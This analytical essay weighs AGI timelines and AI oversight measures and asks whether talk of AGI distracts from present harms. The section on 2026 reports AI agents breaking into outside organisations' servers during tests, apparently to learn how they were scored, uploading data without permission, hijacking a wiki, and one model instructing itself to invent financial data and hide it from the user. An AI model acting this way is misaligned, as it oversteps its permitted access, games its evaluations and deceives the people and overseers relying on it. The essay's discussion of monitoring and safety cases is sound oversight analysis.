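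Many of these projects grow on their own once they exist. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. The effective altruism community has paid for much of the work on AI safety, and according to Forethought it has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large after nine years, but at most 25% larger after one.

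A late date also makes it risky to design plans around today's companies and governments. The transformer is only about nine years old, and the next nine years could change the technology, the leading companies and the people in power as much as the last nine did. Ord therefore suggests spending less time on daily AI news and being more open to proposals that wouldn't work today. Good theory may stay useful through such changes, but an understanding with a company's chief executive may end when that person leaves.

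### Even "long" timelines are now short

Much of this long-term work has to start soon even if AGI is fairly far away. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes how the debate has shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing because the preparations could take just as long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years. In 2016, even the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 was the subject of an 8,500-word post. By April 2025, forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics mostly ranged from 3 to 20 years, so the "long" position had become roughly what the "short" one used to be.

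If an international inspection body takes 12 years to set up, someone who expects AGI in 2038 needs to start now. Toner favours early investment in measuring what AI can do, verifying companies' claims independently, building technical expertise in government and reaching international agreement on safety.

Not everyone's timelines have shortened. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum page with the opening of the essay, wrote that when somebody asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed, and one replied "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suspected that timelines had shortened mostly among people in technology. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives this some support, since researchers' median date for automating all occupations was 2116. But the same researchers gave that outcome close to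 a 10% chance by 2036, and the case for preparing depends more on that chance than on the median.

### Probability times leverage

Choosing between projects requires a way to combine several possible dates. Leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular timeline turned out to be true. A project's value is the probability of each timeline times the project's leverage on that timeline, added up over all of them:

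*V* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃

Suppose project A improves the checks on existing models and will be ready in one year, while project B trains inspectors for a new international body and will be ready in five. The numbers below are invented, and they leave out the possibility that AGI arrives in 2027, before either project is ready.

| | Early (2028–2031) | Middle (2032–2036) | Late (after 2036) | Project's value |
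| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage of A | 10 | 4 | 1 | |
| Leverage of B | 0 | 10 | 12 | |
| Later forecast | 25% | 35% | 40% | A: 4.3, B: 8.3 |
| Earlier forecast | 60% | 30% | 10% | A: 7.3, B: 4.2 |

Under the later forecast, A's value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.40 × 1, or 4.3. B's value is almost twice that, though B would be useless in one case out of four. A is clearly better under the earlier forecast.

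A change in the forecast doesn't always require a change of plan. If the ratio between the chances of the middle and late dates stays the same as in the later forecast, B remains better until the chance of an early date reaches about 46%. A rise from 5% to 25% is therefore no reason to switch to A, but a rise from 40% to 50% is.

The answer is also different for a community than for one team. Suppose a second team on the same project adds only half as much as the first. Under the later forecast, the second team would then add 4.15 by joining B and 4.3 by starting A. Under the earlier forecast, it would add 3.65 by joining A and 4.2 by starting B. Under either forecast, the two teams should work on different projects.

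B may be worth more than zero if AGI comes early. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete research agenda can be useful, because AIs doing research could later take it up. If this were true of B's work and its leverage in the early case were 3, its value under the earlier forecast would rise to 6.0, still below A's 7.3. People would also have to trust the AI that finished the work, and Google DeepMind's plan has the same difficulty.

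Ord applies similar reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It would be the better choice if it were otherwise more than 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project that would be useful either way. For someone who puts that chance at 60%, the book would have to be more than 2.5 times as valuable.

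### Do early dates offer more leverage?

Many people give extra weight to early dates because they think their work would matter more if AGI came soon. Fewer people would be working on the problem, and hurried development would make AI systems more likely to take control from people. Work that plans for an early date can also deal with companies and models that already exist. Better security at those companies may still be useful if AGI comes late, whereas a half-built institution may be of little use if AGI comes early.

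Forethought replies that this leaves out how good the future would be if people did avoid an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if something else, such as a small group seizing power, is likely to ruin the future anyway. Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, two people estimated the chances of getting past the other dangers and multiplied them together. One of them made these estimates for 2027:

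- avoiding an extreme concentration of power: 76%
- avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: 97%
- having people with good enough values in charge: 57%
- avoiding serious failures to work out which values are best or to reconcile different ones: 50%

The product is 0.21 for 2027, compared with 0.27 for 2035. The other person's results were 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035. On these estimates, the future without a takeover is worth roughly 30% to 50% more if the automation comes in 2035. Work in the 2027 case would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 case.

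Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test, so they should focus on early dates. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. It tentatively recommends dates as late as 2045 for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups. It expects the risk of takeover to be lower by then, so there is more likely to be a good future to improve.

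The numbers deserve little trust. The two people's results for the same date differ by a factor of four or five, and Forethought says that making the estimates on a different day could have put 2027 ahead of 2035. The note also seems to contain an arithmetic error, since one person's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Much of that advantage comes from the judgement that China is more likely to lead in 2045 and would concentrate power more than the United States, so someone who rejects that judgement has less reason to prefer 2035. But the general point holds without these numbers, because avoiding one disaster is worth more if people are likely to avoid the others too.

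Forethought deliberately left the likelihood of each date out of its note. For somebody who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk by 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. The note came out ten months before METR's report led several forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027. Anyone who agrees with them should now put more weight on early dates, even if Forethought was right about the leverage.

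### The cost of planning for the wrong date

If people plan for AGI in 2045 and it arrives in 2029, new inspectors will still be in training and any treaty will still be a draft. Companies and governments would have to improvise, and some of their mistakes might be permanent. Ord compares an official who assumes a late date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting until the date is clear will leave only the crudest responses.

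Planning for AGI in 2029 also does harm if it arrives in 2045, though the harm is harder to see. Some researchers will have skipped training that would have made them far more useful by 2045. Shah and colleagues also warn that premature regulation often backfires, and note that removing some airline regulations brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By 2035, China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, which might leave it ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the restrictions, but was focused on shorter timelines.

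When a widely publicised year for AGI passes without incident, many people will decide that the warnings were wrong altogether. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because of the *AI 2027* scenario. If governments then stopped listening, planning for too early a date would have left them unprepared when AGI did arrive.

Emergency powers that let officials take control of an AI company overnight are risky whether AGI comes early or late, because they could help somebody carry out a coup. One of the two people who made Forethought's estimates put the risk of a coup in the United States at about 22% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, compared with 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, assuming in each case that the United States has become dominant. If AGI came late, the government might hold those powers for 20 years without the emergency that justified them. An expiry date would reduce this danger,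 though legislators would have to keep renewing the powers if the threat remained.

Planners can use a simple rule to weigh the two kinds of error. Let *C* be the loss from preparing for an early date when AGI comes late, and *L* the loss from being unprepared when it comes early. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an early date is above *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is about 5%. If *L* is only twice *C*, the threshold is 33%.

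A government can hire a few dozen AI experts so cheaply that even a small chance of early AGI would probably justify it. A long ban on training new models would be much more expensive, so most people would want a higher chance before supporting one. But somebody who thinks AGI could kill everyone may support a ban even if the chance is small. Two people can therefore agree about when AGI will arrive and still want very different kinds of oversight.

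## Which oversight is needed whatever the date of AGI?

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still want much of the same oversight, because an AI agent can do harm by exceeding its instructions long before it is general. How much harm depends largely on what the agent can access and whether anyone checks its actions first. Suppose a hospital uses a model during the day to draft letters, which a secretary reads and sends. At night, the same model can change patient records while nobody is watching. The night work needs far more oversight, although the model and the forecast for AGI are the same.

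Capability matters too, since a skilled agent may gain access its developer never intended. But people can test what a model does now without having to guess when AGI will exist.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI was still testing, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

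Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. That makes the break-ins weaker evidence about ordinary use, but they still affected outside organisations.

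The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government agencies' websites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that Claude took unintended actions on websites, including some US government ones, and that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

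These models were not general by any demanding definition, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 both scored under 10% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. An agent can evidently break into a company even if it is very bad at learning simple games.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that could make escape possible. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous", The Korea Times reports. Governments can deal with agents that break into other people's computers without first resolving that ambiguity.

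### Measures that are useful early or late

The most direct measure is to limit what agents can reach. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments instead. A mistake then affects a copy and not somebody's server. OpenAI requires the limits to hold even against an agent that keeps trying to get past them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on such limits during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

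Such limits are hard to impose. A security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. OpenAI seems to have found an easier way with its stored copies, and it isn't acting alone, since Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier.

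However, stored copies are no use to an agent that has to repair a live website. The owner could instead let the agent edit that one site for an afternoon, without access to customer data or payments, and withdraw the permission when the work is finished.

People also need to be able to stop a system, which first requires them to notice that something is wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI says it didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reveals its plans, such as an intention to cheat.

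Whoever is on duty needs the authority to withdraw an agent's passwords and shut down every copy of it, without waiting for approval from a manager whose product launch would suffer. They also need a way to undo unfinished work, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave both the old and the new set incomplete.

Incident reporting lets other developers look for the same weakness before it does serious damage. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour and a framework for disclosing more. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, even when they cause no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one case, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so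 that it could cite the file. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said models often followed instructions to hide mistakes.

The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company admitted some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

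The new framework would presumably cover a case like the wiki, but OpenAI still decides what to publish. OpenAI warned that the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Ten incidents in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in ten million, so the reports would be more useful if they stated the number of runs.

Outside evaluators can catch problems that a company misses or would rather not see. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). When METR reviewed the company's previous risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey with only 16 respondents. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests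 of the model.

How much an evaluator can contribute depends on its access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But in its autumn study of Anthropic, METR saw a great deal and could publish only a minority of its best evidence. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to rivals.

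### Safety cases before risky training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late.

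Suppose a company wants to train an agent to find security flaws. Its safety case might make the overall claim that the training won't harm anyone outside the company, and support this with three narrower claims:

1. The agent can't reach outside computers. The evidence is that skilled attackers spent a month trying and failed.
2. If it does reach one, a monitor will raise the alarm within a minute. The evidence is a series of staged escapes.
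3. Staff can shut the training down within five minutes of an alarm. The evidence is a record of unannounced drills.

A reviewer can now challenge each claim separately. Perhaps the drills all took place on weekday mornings, or the attackers were less skilled than the new agent will be.

The reviewer should also ask whether one fault could defeat all three protections. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If there is also a 2% chance that a single fault disables all three, for example because one administrator's account controls them, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them, but this works only if the layers don't share a weakness.

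OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI accepts that the requirements slow its releases. The checks are sensible, but all of the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

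The first safety cases will probably be poor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that a mature understanding of AI's risks "could easily take decades". He recommended that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they release and improve their products. Critics could then ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it ever answers the questions it lists as open. Even a weak safety case would be useful, because readers could see which of its claims have no evidence.

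### Duties that begin when a model passes a test

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once a model shows a certain ability, whatever the date. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security once a model can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. The duty begins sooner if AI progress speeds up and never begins if progress stalls before a model reaches that ability.

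*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends thresholds that "demand specific action" when a system crosses them. It suggests that competitors could share work on designing these thresholds, as aircraft manufacturers share safety information. Some companies already have policies that require them to halt development or deployment if their safeguards are inadequate for what a model can do, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

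Regulators could instead use the computing power used in training as the trigger, since it is easier to measure. But Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. A trigger based only on training compute could have missed much of that improvement.

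Capability tests have a different weakness: they become less informative as models improve. Developers often use tests that are easier than the dangerous task, because a model that fails the easy test almost certainly can't do the dangerous one. If the model passes, the developer still doesn't know whether it is dangerous. By February 2026, Claude had become too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be useful, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff, which replaced measurement with the opinions of its own employees.

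Developers can also read the results too late, as may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. According to Zinner, the threshold also requires that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, by July 15, but it was a close call. By METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on November 10, 118 days after July 15. If its pace had doubled by July 15, the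 company made as much progress in those 118 days as it would have made in almost eight months at the old rate. In early November it also admitted to investors that it had in the past recognised such an acceleration only afterwards.

Part of the delay is unavoidable because a benchmark score reflects research that has already been done. Anthropic's policy counts expected progress, which helps a trigger take effect in time, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the company's decision.

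A trigger's effect also depends on the duties attached to it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that people and AI systems do in its AI development. Anthropic's policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Making them binding would require an agreement or a law.

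### Which measures still depend on a date?

Some measures take years to prepare, so waiting for a test result would be too late. A simple calculation shows when this is a problem. Suppose a safeguard must be ready when agents can do a task that takes a person *H* hours. It takes *b* months to build, the developer tests its models every *g* months, and time horizons double every *d* months. Work on the safeguard must then begin when the horizon reaches

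*T* = *H* / 2^((*b* + *g*)/*d*)

The gap between tests matters because a model might cross the threshold the day after a test. The table sets *H* at 167 hours (one working month), assumes a test every three months, and uses invented preparation times.

| Safeguard | Time to build | Start at this horizon, doubling every 4 months | Start at this horizon, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
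| New limits on an agent's access | 1 month | 84 hours | 112 hours |
| A trained team of outside evaluators | 1 year | 12 hours | 38 hours |
| An international inspection body | 5 years | 11 seconds | 20 minutes |

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours. On these assumptions, developers could wait a little before designing the new limits, though the incidents of 2026 are a good reason not to. The evaluators' training is overdue at the faster rate, and the inspection body is overdue at either rate because o1's time horizon passed 20 minutes in 2024.

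Someone who trusts the slowest trend, OpenAI's 80% horizon, would disagree. That horizon stood at roughly 16 minutes in October and may double only every 19 months, so work on the inspection body could wait until the horizon reached about 17 hours. The choice of trigger for a measure that takes five years therefore still depends on disputed timelines.

The objection therefore holds for treaties, inspection bodies, mathematical proofs of safety and the training of specialists. It also holds for the international standards OpenAI has called for on what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards must be. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI hopes such standards would help with differences in technical capacity between countries, but countries with few experts will need years to train more. The objection is much weaker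 for incident reports, access limits, safety cases and the power to stop a system, because companies can introduce these within months and already have agents that need them. It applies partly to outside evaluation, because a company can open its records immediately but there may not be enough qualified people to read them.

Even the slow measures can be justified without a precise date for AGI, as long as there is a serious chance that it comes early. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if the crucial events come in 2027 and have a fallback if they come later. An inspection body could be designed for both cases. In its first year it could collect incident reports and read companies' safety cases, which requires a small staff and no treaty. It could add its own inspections as it trained more people and more countries joined.

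## Do claims of near-term AGI draw attention away from present harms?

Incident reports and limits on access protect people from today's agents as well as from AGI, but many other measures compete for the same officials' time. A committee that spends its spring on superintelligence can't spend it on software that rejects job applicants because of their race. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Critics who share this view make some mix of three claims:

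- Talk of future AGI crowds out discrimination, surveillance, job losses and fraud.
- It serves AI companies, because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power.
- It gives a vague ambition the standing of a scientific goal.

These claims need separate evidence. A vague goal could waste researchers' time, for example, without making anyone less worried about fraud.

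### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that AI research already faced and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse. Salvaggio, one of its sixteen authors, presented the same traps to policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), which supplies some of the examples here.

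- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume they share a goal. In one conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, the meaning of AGI slid from doing almost anything a person can do at a computer to replacing people in "cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio points out that a calculator has done the latter.
- **Supercharging bad science.** If nobody has said what would count as evidence against progress towards AGI, almost any result can count as progress.
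- **Presuming value-neutrality.** A definition of intelligence looks technical but contains a choice about which abilities matter.
- **Goal lottery.** Researchers adopt a goal because money, hardware or prestige happens to favour it. Many chase the top score on a benchmark even when the benchmark says little about real use.
- **Generality debt.** People put off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will make them unnecessary, as when they expand energy use and count on AGI to solve climate change.
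- **Normalized exclusion.** The people a technology will affect have little say in its goals. Trade unions are largely absent from discussions of AGI, though AGI is supposed to transform work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They treat the scheme from Morris and colleagues as a serious attempt to define AGI better, but doubt that a better definition would solve the problem. In their view, people like AGI as a goal largely because it is single and unifying, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. They concede, though, that someone might find a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

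The criticism of vagueness is fair. Jensen Huang, for example, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived but didn't define it. The criticism applies less well to work inside the companies. OpenAI, for instance, measures how often agents complete research tasks of a stated length. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer arguments and examples but don't measure how much worse AGI makes each trap. Benchmark-chasing would probably continue even if everyone stopped using the term "AGI".

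A badly defined goal can still deserve public attention when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* that democracies should decide now whether to allow the pursuit of AGI at all, even if it is a long way off, because the affected public may not get another chance to shape it.

### Do warnings make people worry less about present harms?

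*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

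Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The February study first asked about capability, and the May study about likelihood and impact.

| What people rated | Scale | First study to ask | June study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
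| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. There was no such decrease in June, when the sample was larger. Both increases in the first row were significant, as was the February increase in the second, so reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

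This is good evidence that one frightening article doesn't make its readers forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such articles. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas newspapers and research funders have to divide limited space and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

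### Research papers and news stories

Work on AI safety has grown quickly at research conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. They came to outnumber papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

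However, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences as a whole nearly tripled in size. At the machine learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Ethics research might have grown faster there without the boom in safety research, but the counts can't show that.

Almost three quarters of the new safety papers covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training, rather than speculation about AGI. Work in all three areas can improve products that people use today. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or the control of AI systems.

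Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence for a narrower point, that safety researchers rarely write about the people AI harms. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mention race, and none mentions Black communities. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because Silva and Oduro told the models to classify most work on social bias as ethics. But safety measures themselves cause some of the neglected harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language disadvantage speakers of African American English, and presented this as an ethics problem.

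*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed safety research and found that it addresses a wide range of risks, not mainly existential ones. Its findings probably differ from those of Silva and Oduro's review because that review puts the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category, whereas a broader definition of safety would include it.

News coverage of AI's harms hasn't focused mainly on extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% misuse, and 20% discrimination or toxic content. Another 20% covered safety and failures, a category that includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as threats to humanity.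 An article could count in several categories. The sample excludes articles behind paywalls. The published shares cover the whole period, so they can't show whether discrimination received a smaller share of coverage as warnings about AGI became more common.

Even the figure for discrimination needs some care, because right-leaning American outlets, which covered the subject most (in 36% of their articles), often meant bias against conservatives. A reader could see many stories about AI bias without learning that a mortgage program had turned down Black applicants.

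### What legislators pay attention to

Salvaggio argues that policymakers have adopted the industry's belief in AGI while most researchers doubt it. The article relies on the AAAI survey, whose respondents mostly doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but that is an opinion about a method, not a date. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey did estimate dates, and their answers about tasks leave a substantial chance of AGI by 2036, so an official who prepares for that chance isn't contradicting researchers.

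Politicians do sometimes leave out doubts about what AI can do, though. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. At the first, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its systems couldn't do so yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

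In Leach's account, such promises helped to push present harms aside, along with the belief that nobody can stop AI and the wish to stay ahead of China. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. This is one researcher's reading of the transcripts, and two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns. But it suggests that promises about AGI can distract from present harms just as warnings can, which critics who look only at talk of doom may miss.

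Other evidence from 2026 fits this. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy documents from US states, found that they discuss AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits. In March, a Senate subcommittee turned away from doomsday scenarios and held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. The hearing focused on productivity in health care, manufacturing and robotics rather than on discrimination.

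Party politics may also explain why discrimination gets so little federal action. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that members of Congress agree AI should be impartial but not on how to measure or correct bias. Senator Ted Cruz has complained about political bias at Wikipedia's parent foundation, while Democrats object to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI. Job losses have attracted more bipartisan concern. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026. Fear of powerful AI may well have helped those bills, since a system that could do most jobs would threaten workers before it endangered humanity as a whole.

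People worried about extinction think it is their concern that legislators ignore. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that the European Union's AI Act doesn't directly confront extinction and that California's governor vetoed a bill on the subject in September 2024. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues add that the same governor signed several bills on deepfakes. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the fear of it, and conclude that the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but their examples are easy to check. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

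The effect on funding is harder to assess. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical philosophy paper, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million, and argues that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument. That is reasonable, but the figure doesn't show that work on present harms lost funding, because a donor who fears extinction might not otherwise have given the money to a civil rights group.

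### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

If companies warn about AGI mainly to attract investors, we would expect the warnings to come mostly from people with something to sell, to stay vague, and to concern future products more than current failures. If the warnings are sincere, we would expect them to come also from people who gain nothing by giving them, including some who are worse off for doing so.

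Each explanation has some support. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise the industry freely, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. On the other hand, according to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenAI wasn't using talk of existential risk as a distraction. But a company could easily welcome its chief executive's general remarks about superintelligence and still fear an employee's report of a specific, recent problem.

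The effect of AGI talk on regulation is also a poor test of companies' motives. Swoboda and colleagues think frightening the public would be a risky strategy for a company because it invites stricter rules. Critics of AGI talk disagree about whether it leads to more regulation. The *Nature* editorial argues that doomsday talk weakens calls for regulation, while the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) blames the "myth" of AGI for a climate of fear that can lead to too much regulation. A large company might welcome strict rules if its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them.

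Sincere warnings can also help the industry by accident. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. A reader of the forum post *AGI Hype* believes that AGI is imminent and that people should therefore stop building it, but says policymakers and funders respond only to the claim that it is imminent.

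None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A locksmith profits from talking about burglars, but there may still be burglars.

### Rules that cover both kinds of harm

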